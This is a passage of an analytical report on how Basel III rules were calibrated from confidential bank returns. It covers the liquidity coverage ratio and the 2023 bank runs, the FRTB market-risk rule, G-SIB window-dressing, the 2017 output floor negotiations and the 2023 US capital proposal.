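The Committee could have handled the other rates as it handled the new one for insured household deposits. The Hong Kong regulator, the HKMA (2013), says the reduction from 5% to 3% is subject to specific conditions. One condition, included in the rulebook of the Saudi central bank, SAMA, is that a country using 3% should be able to show that outflows stayed below 3% in past periods of comparable stress. Under the Basel Committee's consolidated rules (2019), the household rates are also only minimums, and countries are supposed to set higher ones where depositors are likely to leave faster. The Committee did not ask for comparable evidence for the 40% rate on company deposits.

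### The runs of March 2023

Ten years later, runs on several banks provided the missing data. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, but the authorities closed it first. Together the two amounts were about 85% of its deposits. On 10 March, Signature Bank in New York lost about a fifth of its deposits within hours.

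More than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and most came from technology companies and their investors, many of whom knew one another. The LCR assumes that companies withdraw 40% of such deposits over 30 days, or 25% if they use the accounts for payments and similar services. At Silicon Valley Bank, the outflow reached 25% in one day and would have passed even the 2010 rate of 75% on the second.

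American rules exempted banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size and type from the LCR, so the bank's collapse was not strictly a failure of the ratio. But Credit Suisse was subject to it, and reported an LCR of about 150% on 14 March 2023. Five days later, the Swiss authorities arranged its emergency sale to UBS.

Two or three runs at unusual banks do not show that 40% is wrong for company deposits in general. The Committee never aimed to cover the worst case, and its 2013 text warns that the assumptions may not capture all periods of stress. Most banks also depend far less on such customers. If the company deposits in the worked example had run off at 85%, the bank's LCR under the 2013 rules would have been 95% instead of 119%, leaving it slightly short of cash over the month. A bank funded almost entirely by such deposits could not have covered the withdrawals.

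The speed of the runs is a harder problem for the ratio. The LCR is meant to give managers and supervisors 30 days to act, and it counts inflows over the whole month. In a two-day run, most of those inflows have not yet arrived, and a bank may be unable to sell or pledge its bonds in time. Raising the outflow rate makes a bank hold more liquid assets but doesn't make them faster to turn into cash.

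## Checking what banks report: test portfolios, the trading-book rule and window-dressing

A return can pass all the workbook's checks and still mislead if the bank's model is too optimistic, if the bank has assumed the worst about a new rule, or if it shrank its balance sheet for the reporting date. The Committee has run into all three problems since 2013, and each needed a different kind of check.

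### One set of positions, many models

In QIS 4, the American agencies had compared several banks' estimates for the same loans. After the crisis, the Committee made this a regular method. It drew up hypothetical positions, and each bank ran them through the model it used for its real capital requirement. Since the positions were the same, any difference in the results had to come from the models or from the supervisors who approved them.

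The Committee published its first results in January 2013. They covered market risk, the risk that price changes cause losses on the securities and derivatives in a bank's trading book. About 15 large banks valued some two dozen portfolios. For one of the most diversified portfolios, the capital requirement ranged from €13.4 million at one bank to €34.2 million at another.

Supervisors caused some of this spread. The core of the requirement at the time was:

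capital = multiplier × value at risk + multiplier × stressed value at risk

Value at risk is the ten-day loss that a bank expects to exceed only one time in a hundred. The stressed version repeats the calculation with prices from a crisis. The capital requirement is the sum of the two figures times a multiplier of at least 3, which a supervisor who distrusts the bank's model can raise. Suppose two banks both calculate a value at risk of €2 million and a stressed value of €4 million. If one has a multiplier of 3 and the other has a multiplier of 4, their requirements are €18 million and €24 million, even though their models produced the same figures.

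The Committee traced roughly a quarter of the spread to supervisors' decisions, such as higher multipliers and restrictions on what a model could cover. Most of the rest came from the banks' own modelling choices. Banks used different lengths of price history, and some gave recent days more weight. Some measured ten-day losses directly, while others calculated a one-day loss and multiplied it by the square root of ten. The rules allowed all of this. In December 2013 the Committee published a second exercise with more complex positions, in which the spread was typically wider.

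In a parallel study of loans, published in July 2013, 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions estimated the risk of the same governments, banks and large companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was. To show the effect on capital, the Committee calculated how a 10% capital ratio would change if a bank's estimates matched the middle of the group. If the bank's RWA rose from 100 to 125, for example, its ratio would fall to 8%. The change was about two percentage points in either direction for the most extreme banks, and less than one point for 22 of the 32.

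The July report also included a statistical analysis of more than 100 banks, which attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in their average risk weights to real differences in their assets. This is more reassuring than the trading results, but it measures something else. In the test portfolios, every bank assesses the same assets, so all of the spread comes from differences in practice.

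A test portfolio can show that banks disagree, but not which of them is right. If all 32 banks had underestimated the risk of lending to governments by the same amount, the exercise would have shown no disagreement. Checking the estimates against actual defaults takes a long time, because large companies and governments rarely default. Banks also know they are being tested, and a bank that wants to keep its model has a reason to give an answer close to those of other banks. Repeated tests may therefore make models more alike without making them more accurate.

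Still, when every bank assesses the same list of borrowers, a bank with an unusually low capital requirement can't explain it by saying that its customers are unusually safe, as it could in ordinary returns on its real loans.

### The trading-book rule and its estimates

By then the Committee was rewriting the market-risk rules, because trading losses in the crisis had far exceeded the capital that banks held against them. It published the new standard in January 2016. Banks could use internal models only for those trading desks that passed certain tests, and the models had to measure the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases instead of value at risk. The standard also brought a new standardised approach. Under this approach, a bank multiplies its exposure to each price by a risk weight and combines the results. For two positions *a* and *b*:

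capital = √(a² + b² + 2 × ρ × a × b)

A position that gains when prices fall has a negative sign, and the rule sets the correlation ρ. Opposite positions largely cancel out when ρ is high and don't offset each other at all when it is zero.

Estimates of the cost varied widely. The Committee published an interim study in November 2015 and a new estimate with the final text two months later. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which represents derivatives dealers, led a rival study with other industry bodies in 2016.

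| Estimate | Measure | Change in market-risk requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2015 | Weighted average | +74% |
| | Simple average | +41% |
| | Median | +18% |
| Committee, January 2016 | Weighted average | +40% |
| | Median | +22% |
| Industry, 2016 | Total for participating banks | about +50% to +140% |
| Committee, January 2019, revised rule | Weighted average | +22% |

The gap between 74% and 18% in the first study came largely from one bank. Across the 44 banks with usable data, the market-risk changes would have raised total capital requirements by 4.7%. Without the bank with the largest market-risk RWA, the increase would have been 2.3%. That bank therefore accounted for about half the increase, and nobody outside the authorities could tell whether it was heavily exposed or had misread the proposal.

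The industry range was so wide mainly because the estimates depended on how many trading desks would be allowed to use internal models. A desk without approval has to use the standardised approach, which usually requires more capital. No bank could know in 2016 which of its desks would pass, so even an accurate return had to include a guess about supervisors' future decisions. An industry body that opposes the rule has little reason to assume that many desks will pass.

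ISDA has kept using impact studies in this way. *Isda's Basel III playbook* (Becker, 2026), a profile of ISDA chief executive Scott O'Malia, sums up the approach in its subtitle, "speak softly and carry a big QIS".

In January 2019 the Committee revised the rule before most countries had adopted it. It cut the standardised risk weights for interest rates by 30% and those for currencies by half. A bank with an open currency position of €100 million would need €15 million of capital instead of €30 million, before any discount for major currencies. The Committee also introduced an intermediate zone for desks that narrowly failed one of the tests for internal models, and relaxed the conditions for modelling prices that are rarely observed. It estimated that market-risk requirements would rise by about 22% on average, compared with 40% under the 2016 text.

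Like the 2013 changes to the liquidity rates, these changes mostly reduced the burden on banks. But exchange rates are public, so an outsider can check a currency risk weight much more easily than the share of company deposits that would leave in a panic. A major currency loses 30% within a few weeks only in an exceptional crisis, so there was a case for a lower weight that did not depend on what banks said the higher one would cost them.

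The calibration is still in dispute. In December 2026 the European Commission was likely to drop a planned rebate on the standardised approach, according to *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026). Dealers wanted a new correlation parameter instead, to recognise that losses in different asset classes do not all happen together.

### Returns that were too cautious

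Once the rule was final, banks reported its effect in the half-yearly monitoring exercise. The Committee found that several G-SIBs were overstating their requirements because of their holdings of investment funds.

Under the new rule, a bank that can see what a fund owns may "look through" it and treat the contents as its own positions. For some funds, it may instead use the index that the fund follows or the limits in the fund's mandate. If the bank can do none of these, it must put the fund into a category called "other sector", which has the highest risk weight for shares. The Basel Committee reports that these banks assumed they could use none of the alternatives and put all the affected funds into that category.

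The effect can be very large if the fund is part of a hedge. Suppose a bank holds €100 million of a fund that follows a major share index, and has sold €100 million of futures on the same index. If it can treat the fund as the index, both positions have a risk weight of 15%. The weighted positions are +€15 million and −€15 million, so they offset each other and the requirement is close to zero. If the fund goes in the "other sector" category instead, it has a weight of 70% and a correlation of zero with the futures. The requirement is then √(70² + 15²), or about €72 million, for a position with almost no risk.

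The Committee has corrected for this in two ways. For the reporting dates from June 2019 to June 2020, it set the effect of the market-risk rule to zero for three banks. Since the end of 2020, it has used the banks' figures but counted only 20% of the part that comes from funds in the "other sector" category. It chose 20% on the assumption that banks would eventually look through some of these funds, which would lower the requirement and allow more offsetting.

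A hypothetical sample shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose its banks together need €1,000 billion of capital under the current rules. Three banks report that the market-risk rule will add €30 billion, of which €25 billion comes from funds. All other changes across the sample add €10 billion.

| Treatment of the three banks | Total increase | Published average |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | €40bn | +4.0% |
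| Market-risk effect set to zero | €10bn | +1.0% |
| 20% of the fund component counted | €20bn | +2.0% |

If the Committee moves from the second method to the third, the average doubles even though nothing has changed at any bank. The Basel Committee says the higher impact on large banks since the end of 2020 may partly reflect a similar change, the return of market-risk results that it had previously excluded. It also mentions temporary relief during the pandemic, which lowered current requirements in some countries and so made the increase under the final rules look larger.

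Setting the effect to zero was crude because it removed any real increase along with the exaggeration. Counting 20% keeps the rest of the bank's return, but it applies the same percentage to every bank. If a bank can't find out what a fund owns, its cautious figure is correct, but the Committee still reduces it.

These decisions can affect the total capital shortfall as well as the average increase. In one monitoring round after 2017, the shortfall reached €36.1 billion, including €30.2 billion at Group 1 banks. Risk.net's headline, *Higher market risk raises Basel III capital shortfall to €36bn*, attributes the rise to market risk.

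#### Can outsiders trust an adjusted average?

An unadjusted average would have been worse, since it would have treated hedged positions as large risks. The Committee also disclosed the 20%, the reason for it and the number of banks it set to zero, and at the time it labelled the affected tables "reduced estimation bias".

But the Committee wrote the rule and has an interest in showing that banks can afford it. This correction lowers the estimated cost, and so does the assumption that a bank with missing data will see no change. Both may be right, but outsiders have to take the Committee's word that there are no equally large errors in the other direction. They also can't tell from the published average whether the 20% is a careful judgement based on the banks' records or a convenient round number.

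The Committee could remove much of the doubt by always publishing the average with and without the adjustment. This would show whether the adjustment matters, without identifying any bank as long as enough banks were affected. The Committee could also ask a few of the banks to do the proper calculation for a sample of their funds and compare the result with 20%.

It is unclear why the banks chose such cautious assumptions. They may have hoped to make the rule look expensive while national governments were still deciding how to adopt it. Or they may have wanted to avoid the cost of collecting data on the contents of hundreds of funds, since a bank gains little by doing so years before the rule takes effect. A regulator can't tell these motives apart from the return alone, because both lead to the same high number.

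### Shrinking for the reporting date

With the capital surcharge for G-SIBs, banks have the opposite incentive. The surcharge depends on a score that measures how important a bank is to the world's financial system, and a lower score means a lower requirement. The Committee calculates the score from 13 indicators, including total exposures, cross-border lending and derivatives:

score = 10,000 × sum over 13 indicators of (weight × bank's amount ÷ total for the sample)

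The sample consists mainly of the world's 75 largest banks. The surcharge is 1% of risk-weighted assets at a score of 130, 1.5% at 230, 2% at 330, 2.5% at 430 and 3.5% at 530. Until the recent reform, banks reported most of the indicators as of the end of their financial year, a date they know in advance.

Suppose a bank has a score of 232 and RWA of €600 billion. It accounts for 6% of the sample's derivatives that banks trade directly with each other and with customers, measured by notional amount, the sum used to calculate payments. This indicator has a weight of 6.67%, so it adds 40 points to the bank's score. If the bank cuts these derivatives by 10% before the end of December, its score falls by about 4 points to 228. Its surcharge then drops from 1.5% to 1%, which lowers the CET1 capital it must hold by €3 billion for a year, even though it can rebuild the positions in January.

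This is called window-dressing. It also harms banks that don't do it, because the scores are relative. The Basel Committee points out that when one bank corrects its data, every bank's score changes. Similarly, if the sample's derivatives total falls by 5% at the end of the year, a bank whose own derivatives stay constant and had contributed 40 points to its score will see that contribution rise to 42.

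The Basel Committee called window-dressing "unacceptable" in 2018. Banks could improve their leverage ratio by cutting repos, which are short-term loans secured by securities, at the end of a quarter. In 2019 the Committee changed the disclosure rules to reduce these swings, requiring large banks to publish figures based on daily averages for such transactions. The G-SIB score still used year-end data. It was hard to prove that the score caused the year-end falls, because trading is quiet in late December anyway, and taxes on banks, stress tests and other rules also use year-end figures.

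#### What the impact-study data showed

In 2023 the Committee used an impact study to collect the missing evidence. It asked for quarterly figures from the start of 2010 to mid-2022, so it could compare each year-end with the quarter-ends on either side and with the years before the surcharge applied. The sample of 70 banks covered 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, analysed the bank-level data, which they could use only on BIS premises.

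They measured how far a bank's activity at the end of the year fell below its level three months before and three months after:

year-end fall = (average of September and March − December) ÷ average of September and March

Since 2016, when the surcharge began to apply, the fall has been largest at the banks with the most to gain.

| Banks | Number | Average year-end fall in derivatives |
|---|---|---|
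| Whole sample | 70 | 9% |
| Banks with a large trading business | 36 | 14% |
| Of those, banks for which the G-SIB surcharge is the binding one | 17 | 18% |
| Of those, banks typically just below a threshold | 10 | 22% |

These averages do not prove that the surcharge was the cause, because banks near a threshold may differ in other ways. The authors therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. They took 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a threshold and compared them with the other 55, before and after 2016:

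effect = change at banks just below a threshold − change at other banks

Comparing the two groups cancels out anything that affects both equally, such as slow trading at Christmas. Before 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5% at the end of the year. Afterwards, the other banks kept reducing theirs by about 5%, while the reduction at the 15 banks grew to more than 20% in 2019. After allowing for size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimate that the surcharge increased the year-end reduction by 8 percentage points.

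The 15 banks had derivatives with a notional amount of €351 trillion, so 8% is about €28 trillion, which the paper rounds to €30 trillion. That is about half of the year-end fall and close to 5% of the world total. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), a later summary by the same authors, gives a range of 3% to 5%. This is a large reduction for an indicator with a weight of only 6.67%.

The amount is somewhat uncertain because the formula printed in the working paper lacks a factor of one half and would give twice the fall defined above. The authors interpret their results as ordinary percentage falls, and they say elsewhere in the paper that a value of −100% means activity more than doubled, which fits the ordinary definition. If they used the formula as printed, the effect would be closer to €15 trillion.

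The comparison also rests on only 15 banks, and data for euro-area banks start in 2014. The yearly difference between the groups is statistically significant from 2017 to 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021. One reason the authors give is that they had to keep each bank in the same group throughout, although some had moved away from their threshold by then. The estimated effect for repos was larger, at 13 points, but only marginally significant, and the authors treat it with caution.

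Another problem is that banks are grouped by their scores, which window-dressing lowers. A bank that shrinks every December for some other reason could end up just below a threshold and be counted as evidence of window-dressing. This probably matters little, because in the example above a 10% cut moved the score by 4 points, while the group covers a range of 40. The result also held for other ranges, including some that extended above the threshold.

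### Averages instead of a single day

On the day the study appeared, the Basel Committee (2024) proposed calculating the scores from averages over the year. It asked whether banks should average quarterly, monthly or daily figures, and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. The choice matters a lot for the bank in the example if it cuts its derivatives by 10% for only the last five trading days of the year.

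| Figures used | Fall in the reported amount | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end only | 10% | 4 points |
| Average of quarter-ends | 2.5% | 1 point |
| Average of month-ends | 0.8% | 0.3 points |
| Daily average | 0.2% | 0.1 points |

The bank needs to lose 3 points to get below 230, and one brief cut is enough only under the year-end rule. Under quarter-end averages, it could still get below 230 by making the cut four times a year. Under daily averages, it would have to keep its derivatives lower for most of the year, so it really would be smaller.

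Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that they did not believe the proposal was "founded on robust evidence". They opposed daily and monthly averages and preferred quarter-end data. The study's weaknesses support some of their doubts about its €30 trillion figure. They give much less reason to doubt that window-dressing occurs, because the falls are largest where the surcharge gives banks the strongest reason to window-dress. The associations' argument about cost is better, since some of the 13 indicators are hard to calculate every day and a bank far from any threshold has nothing to gain from window-dressing. The Basel Committee had itself asked about applying the change to fewer banks.

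The Basel Committee (2026) published the final amendments on 16 October 2026, together with a consultation on the wider G-SIB method. Later that month, Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, reported that raising the reporting threshold from €200 billion to €350 billion of total exposures would cut by 60% the number of banks that report without being in the main sample. These banks do not enter the totals used for the scores, so the scores would not change, but the Committee would have less warning of a fast-growing bank.

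### Which answer pays

Before relying on a confidential return, a regulator should ask whether the respondent gains from a high answer or a low one. A bank gains from a high answer when a regulator asks what a proposed rule would cost, because a high estimate may persuade the regulator to soften the rule. It gains from a low answer when the figure sets its own requirement, as the G-SIB score does. A bank's incentive can change once a country adopts a rule, because the same return that used to help it argue against the rule now determines how much capital it must hold.

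Some banks have reasons both to overstate and to understate the cost of a proposed rule. A bank that reports high default estimates makes a proposed formula look expensive, but it also tells its supervisor that its borrowers are weak. A bank that has spent heavily on an internal model may want the new rules to go ahead, which gives it a reason to report that they are affordable.

A respondent's incentives show where an error is likely, but not whether there is one or how large it is. A regulator still needs a figure that the respondent had no chance, or no reason, to adjust. The Committee got one for the G-SIB score by asking banks for data from other dates, including years before the surcharge existed. For internal models, it compared banks' results on identical positions. It had no such figure to check banks' cautious reporting on investment funds, so it had to choose the 20% itself.

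## The output floor of 2017: fitting a rule to an agreed limit on total capital

Test portfolios had shown that internal models gave very different answers for the same assets, but not whose answer was right. The Committee's remedy was the output floor, whose level the governors agreed in December 2017:

RWA = the higher of (RWA with internal models) and (72.5% × RWA under the standardised approaches)

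Suppose a bank has RWA of 60 with its models and 100 under the standardised approaches. The floor raises its RWA to 72.5 and its required capital by about 21%, from 4.2 to 5.1 at a ratio of 7%. If its modelled RWA were 80, it would need no extra capital. The Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* (2017) describes the floor as a cap of 27.5% on what a bank can save by using models.

The floor applies to the total, so a bank may keep a very low figure for one portfolio if its models reduce RWA less on the others. The total also includes operational risk, which adds the same amount to both calculations because the 2017 package abolished internal models for it. If the bank in the example has another 20 of RWA for operational risk, its totals are 80 and 120. The floor is then 87 and adds 7 instead of 12.5. If RWA for operational risk later drop to 10, the floor adds 9.75. Central Banking's *Revised Basel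 output floor could hit US banks after all* warned that a lower charge for operational risk could make the floor constrain the rest of a bank's business more.

### The governors' instruction

In January 2016 the governors told the Committee to finish its work on internal models by the end of the year and to run an impact study during that work. The Committee was then to "focus on not significantly increasing overall capital requirements" (Basel Committee, 2016). The governors repeated the instruction that September in the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision announce progress in finalising post-crisis regulatory reforms*.

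As with Basel II, the study had to show whether the new rules kept total capital within a limit set in advance. A Committee official said in a 2016 speech, which The Asian Banker reprinted as *Bank capital*, that the aim was to make capital ratios credible again, not to raise requirements.

The instruction put no number on "significantly" and left open whether "overall" meant the world's banks taken together or the banks of each region. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member governments meet, took the stricter view. In *Finalizing the post crisis Basel reforms* (2016), it expected no significant increase in the total and "therefore" no significant differences for specific regions. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a total can stay the same while one region's requirement rises and another's falls. The European Banking Federation went further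 in its *EBF letter to the Basel Committee* (2016), asking for no significant impact on any jurisdiction. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *G20 leaders communique Hangzhou summit* (2016), the leaders of the G20 countries supported the limit "across the banking sector" and also wanted a level playing field, which could support either reading.

### How the negotiators reached 72.5%

American regulators had long distrusted internal models. European and Japanese authorities considered the models more accurate in many cases, and argued that a high floor would require too much capital from banks with many low-risk assets. A new floor would also affect large American banks less, since a US law, the Collins Amendment, already imposed one on them.

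Late in 2016, Andreas Dombret of the Bundesbank said that preventing a floor was a priority for Germany, as Treasury & Risk's *Global Bank Regulators Stick to Their Guns* (2016) reported. The governors had planned to settle the package in early January 2017 but postponed the meeting because the floor's design and level were still open, according to *Reform of the Basel framework* by BaFin, the German supervisor. GlobalCapital's *The beginning of the end for Basel?* described the remaining fight as one over where to set the floor between 60% and 90%. By June the draft range was 70% to 75%, according to Agence Europe's *Finalisation of Basel III regulations, Europe and America still differ*.

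That month François Villeroy de Galhau, the governor of the Bank of France, rejected a floor of 75%. His *Banking risks, regulations and supervision* (2017) argued that the standardised approach would then become the constraint for half of the international banks. GlobalCapital's *When does Basel III become Basel IV?* reported that the Bank of France put the share at a quarter for a floor of 70%. Outsiders could not check either figure, because the Committee had not yet published its impact study.

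In October, negotiators split the difference between Europe's 70% and America's 75%, according to BusinessMirror's *Regulators seek Washington breakthrough in Basel talks*. For the bank in the example, a 70% floor would raise required capital by 17%, and a 75% floor by 25%. Stefan Ingves, the Committee's chairman, did not claim that the number had a technical basis. "One has to be mindful of the fact that this is a negotiation," he said in American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital ‘floor’ for remaining Basel rules* (2017), before calling 72.5% "a very good number".

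Bloomberg View's *Basel III Is Too Kind to Europe's Banks* (2017) pointed out that the Committee had won the Europeans over by lowering the standardised risk weights for some company loans and mortgages, as well as through the percentage. The floor is a percentage of standardised RWA, so lower weights reduce it too. If standardised RWA in the example drop by 5%, from 100 to 95, the floor falls from 72.5 to 68.9, a bigger concession than moving the percentage from 72.5% to 70%.

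The agreement also gave banks time to adjust. The schedule in the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) started in 2022 and ran for five years, and its first three steps would have had no effect on the bank in the example.

| Start of year | Floor | Rise in the example bank's required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50% | 0 |
| 2023 | 55% | 0 |
| 2024 | 60% | 0 |
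| 2025 | 65% | 8% |
| 2026 | 70% | 17% |
| 2027 | 72.5% | 21% |

Countries could also cap the rise in a bank's RWA at 25% during these years. The governors later moved the whole schedule back by a year.

### The same rules, measured twice

The Committee published its cumulative impact study on the day of the agreement. The study used balance sheets from the end of 2015 and covered 248 banks, but only 71 large international banks and 42 others supplied enough data for the overall estimate. Thirteen days later, the EBA published its own estimate for European banks, which used the same balance-sheet date and rules and followed the Committee's method closely.

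The European Banking Authority's *Ad Hoc Cumulative Impact Assessment of the Basel Reform Package* (2017) put the increase in Tier 1 MRC at 12.9% for all 88 banks in its sample and 14.1% for the 36 large ones. These figures exclude the old Basel I-based floor from the starting point. Including it, as the Committee did, lowers them to 11.4% and 12.4%. The table uses the Committee's starting point for both studies.

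| Large international banks, end of 2015 | Worldwide (71 banks) | Europe (36 banks) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Tier 1 MRC | −0.5% | +12.4% |
| From credit risk (percentage points) | +1.4 | +5.9 |
| From operational risk | −3.0 | +2.7 |
| From the output floor | +1.9 | +4.4 |
| From the leverage ratio | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| CET1 ratio, before and after | 11.5% → 11.6% | 12.2% → 10.8% |
| Total capital shortfall | €90.7bn | €36.7bn |

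The floor would set the requirement for about a third of the large banks in each sample, well below the half that Villeroy de Galhau had feared with a 75% floor. But it would raise European banks' capital requirements by more than twice as much on average.

Both studies probably overstated the cost somewhat. Banks had filled in their returns in 2016, based on the Committee's earlier proposals, and the analysts could not account for every later concession with that data. For example, they could not include a cut from 45% to 40% in the loss rate that the rules prescribe for some unsecured company loans.

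Five days before the EBA's report, Bloomberg View wrote that the authority expected no great impact on capital ratios. That is hard to reconcile with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the average CET1 ratio of large banks.

### How the gains and losses cancelled

Requirements fell by an average of 0.5% worldwide, which met the governors' instruction almost exactly, but the change varied widely between banks. Requirements fell by more than 7.5% at a quarter of the large banks and rose by more than 12.9% at another quarter. Among G-SIBs, the average change was −1.4% and the median was +9.7%, so a few very large banks must have had large reductions.

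The Basel Committee did not divide this result by region, but it left a clue. To compare large and small banks, it picked out the countries that had supplied data on both, and reported that requirements at their 46 large banks rose by 14.4%. From the list of participants, these were banks in eight European countries, Japan, Canada and South Africa. The other 25 included all seven American and all six Chinese banks in the overall estimate. If the two groups each accounted for half of the required capital, the change for the 25 follows from the average:

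0.5 × 14.4% + 0.5 × change for the other 25 = −0.5%

Their requirements would have fallen by 15.4%. If the 46 banks accounted for only 40% of the total, the fall would have been about 10%.

The Basel Committee published the regional figures in October 2018, in its study of balance sheets at the end of 2017. Requirements rose by 20.2% in Europe and fell by 2.1% in the Americas and 4.3% in the rest of the world. The average change was a 3.6% rise. The shares in this table are illustrative, but they reproduce that average.

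| Region | Share of required capital | Change | Effect on the average (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 30% | +20.2% | +6.1 |
| Americas | 25% | −2.1% | −0.5 |
| Rest of the world | 45% | −4.3% | −1.9 |
| All | 100% | | +3.6 |

Much of the contrast in the 2015 data came from operational risk. The new formula cut the capital requirement for operational risk by 25% for large banks worldwide but raised it by 26% for large banks in Europe. American banks had held more capital against this risk under their old models, so supervisors expected them to gain the most, according to *JP, Citi may not see capital benefit from new op risk rules*.

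Analysts without access to the returns had estimated the European effect quite well. In October 2017, Stuart Graham of Autonomous Research expected a floor of 72.5% to raise the RWA of Europe's 40 largest banks by 14%. He thought this was consistent with a worldwide rise of 5% to 10%, which turned out to be much too high. The returns were most useful for revealing the reductions elsewhere that allowed the package to meet the limit.

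European G-SIBs, however, accounted for less than half of the €85.7 billion shortfall among G-SIBs worldwide.

### What moved the later estimates

Between the two studies, the shortfall of large banks fell from €90.7 billion to €25.8 billion, mainly because they held more capital, according to the Basel Committee (2018). Extra capital reduces a shortfall but does not change what the rules require, and the estimated change in MRC rose over the same two years, from −0.5% to +3.6%.

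Nearly half of the rise in the estimate came from adding the market-risk rule, which the first study had treated as already in force. Without that rule, the new estimate was 1.7%. The Committee attributed the rest of the rise partly to the old floor contributing less to the starting point, and partly to more cautious assumptions about how some countries would apply the operational-risk formula.

That formula first sets a basic requirement from a measure of the bank's income and expenses. It charges 12% of the first €1 billion of this measure, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. The result is then multiplied by a factor that depends on the bank's past losses:

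multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average yearly losses ÷ basic requirement)^0.8)

A bank with €10 billion on the income measure has a basic requirement of €1.47 billion. If it has lost an average of €200 million a year, the multiplier is 1.25 and the requirement rises to €1.84 billion. But if its country sets the multiplier to one for all banks, the requirement stays at €1.47 billion.

In 2017 few countries had decided whether to set the operational risk multiplier to one. The Committee assumed they would wherever the national supervisor said it was likely, or wherever that gave the lower average requirement. Under the more cautious assumptions of 2018, the contribution of operational risk went from −3.0 points to −0.1, a change of 2.9 points, which is larger than the whole like-for-like increase of 2.2 points. The slight fall announced with the agreement therefore depended on favourable assumptions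 about laws that countries had not yet written.

The EBA's estimates stayed high for years. They were 16.7% on data from the end of 2017 (RegTech Analyst) and 15.4% two years later (Financial Institutions News, 2020). ING's *Full Basel reforms to further increase European banks’ capital requirements* gives 13.7%, with limited shortfalls, for another round covering 99 banks. The 16.7% estimate is not directly comparable with the 12.9% for 2015 because it also includes the market-risk rule.

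By the end of 2024, just before the EU applied most of the package, the Committee's estimate for Europe had fallen to 2.5%. Stricter supervision of models probably contributed. Villeroy de Galhau had proposed tighter controls on models in exchange for a lower floor, and the euro area's supervisor was already reviewing them. If such a review raises the example bank's modelled RWA from 60 to 68, the floor adds only 4.5 instead of 12.5. The bank needs the same amount of capital either way, but the impact study no longer attributes most of the increase to the floor.

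### Was the limit a good target?

Without the limit, there would probably have been no floor, because the Committee needed the consent of countries that had opposed one altogether. According to BaFin's annual report for 2017, its president, Felix Hufeld, said that he had not wanted a floor at any level and that the compromise was "probably right on the limits" of what his authority could accept. A promise about total capital gave officials like him something to show their banks and ministers.

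The limit on total capital also suited a reform aimed at outliers. The Committee found that average risk weights rose most at the banks whose models had given the lowest results compared with the standardised approach. The standard deviation of large banks' average modelled risk weights fell from 12.2 to 9.8 percentage points. A rule that corrects unusually low figures should raise requirements sharply at some banks and change little at most others. If the affected banks are concentrated in one region, the floor can't raise their requirements as intended and also meet the Council's demand for no significant regional differences.

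Europeans could reply that their banks' figures were low because the banks held safe assets. The impact study gives this only limited support. Among large banks, the share of mortgages in the portfolio explained just 1.3% of the variation in how much requirements changed. But the study did not test whether Dutch or Swedish mortgages, for example, are safer than others, which would require default records from bad years as well as good ones.

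The stronger objection, as with Basel II, is that the limit had nothing to do with safety. This time, banks had also calculated part of the existing total using models the governors distrusted. Mario Draghi, who chaired the governors' group, said some banks had used their models to reduce their capital needs imprudently. If so, the existing total was too low. Suppose ten banks should each hold 10, but two have models that give 7. The total is 94, and correcting the two models raises it to 100. To keep it at 94, the Committee would have to cut the other eight banks' requirements by 7.5%, although those requirements were already correct.

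In the 2017 package, the cut in requirements for operational risk offset most of the increases from credit risk and the output floor. That cut may have been justified, since losses from the financial crisis had inflated the old requirements, but the fact that the package met the agreed limit on total capital doesn't show that it was.

The governors had a better reason for leaving total capital unchanged than the Committee had with Basel II, because in 2010 they had checked the level of capital against past losses. But they had expressed the result as 7% of RWA, which gave less protection than they intended at any bank whose models understated its RWA.

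The Committee could have made the bargain easier to judge by publishing the regional effects of floors at 70%, 72.5% and 75% before the governors chose. It had the final returns by December 2016, a year before the decision, and regional averages need not identify any bank. Legislators could then have seen the effects of the rule they were being asked to adopt. The agreement did not hold in the US, where regulators have since abandoned the floor they fought for, according to Central Banking's *US blows the floors off Basel III*.

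## The US proposal of 2023: a public rule resting on confidential data

The United States helped negotiate the 2017 package, but its regulators still had to turn it into American rules. On 27 July 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC proposed a version for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. They estimated that it would raise these banks' CET1 capital requirement by 16%. Much of the evidence for that figure was in confidential returns. A US court may strike down a rule if the agency withheld the evidence behind it.

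The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposal by 4 votes to 2 and the FDIC's board by 3 to 2, according to Regulatory Report's *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30* (2023). Jonathan McKernan, who voted against it at the FDIC, complained that the data and calibration methods behind large parts of the proposal were not public.

### Where the 16% came from

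The agencies relied heavily on impact-study returns from 2021. Banks had completed these two years before the US proposal, so they had applied the Basel text and guessed how the United States would adopt it. The proposal then departed from that text. For example, the agencies set risk weights for mortgages and other retail loans above the Basel standard, so that large banks would not gain an advantage over small ones. The returns therefore probably understated the capital that the rule would require for these loans.

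The Financial Services Forum (2026), the largest banks' own association, reports a study of the proposed US rule based on its members' mid-2023 balance sheets. Required capital would rise by about 25%, and by roughly another 5% because of higher G-SIB surcharges. The agencies' estimate for the largest banks was 19%. Baer (2024), testifying to Congress for the banks, called the agencies' numbers "clearly understated".

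The Forum's data matched the rule better, but its members wanted the rule withdrawn and so stood to gain from a high estimate. Outsiders could not determine whose estimate was more accurate, because the banks' submissions to the Forum were as confidential as their returns to the agencies.

### The duty to show the evidence

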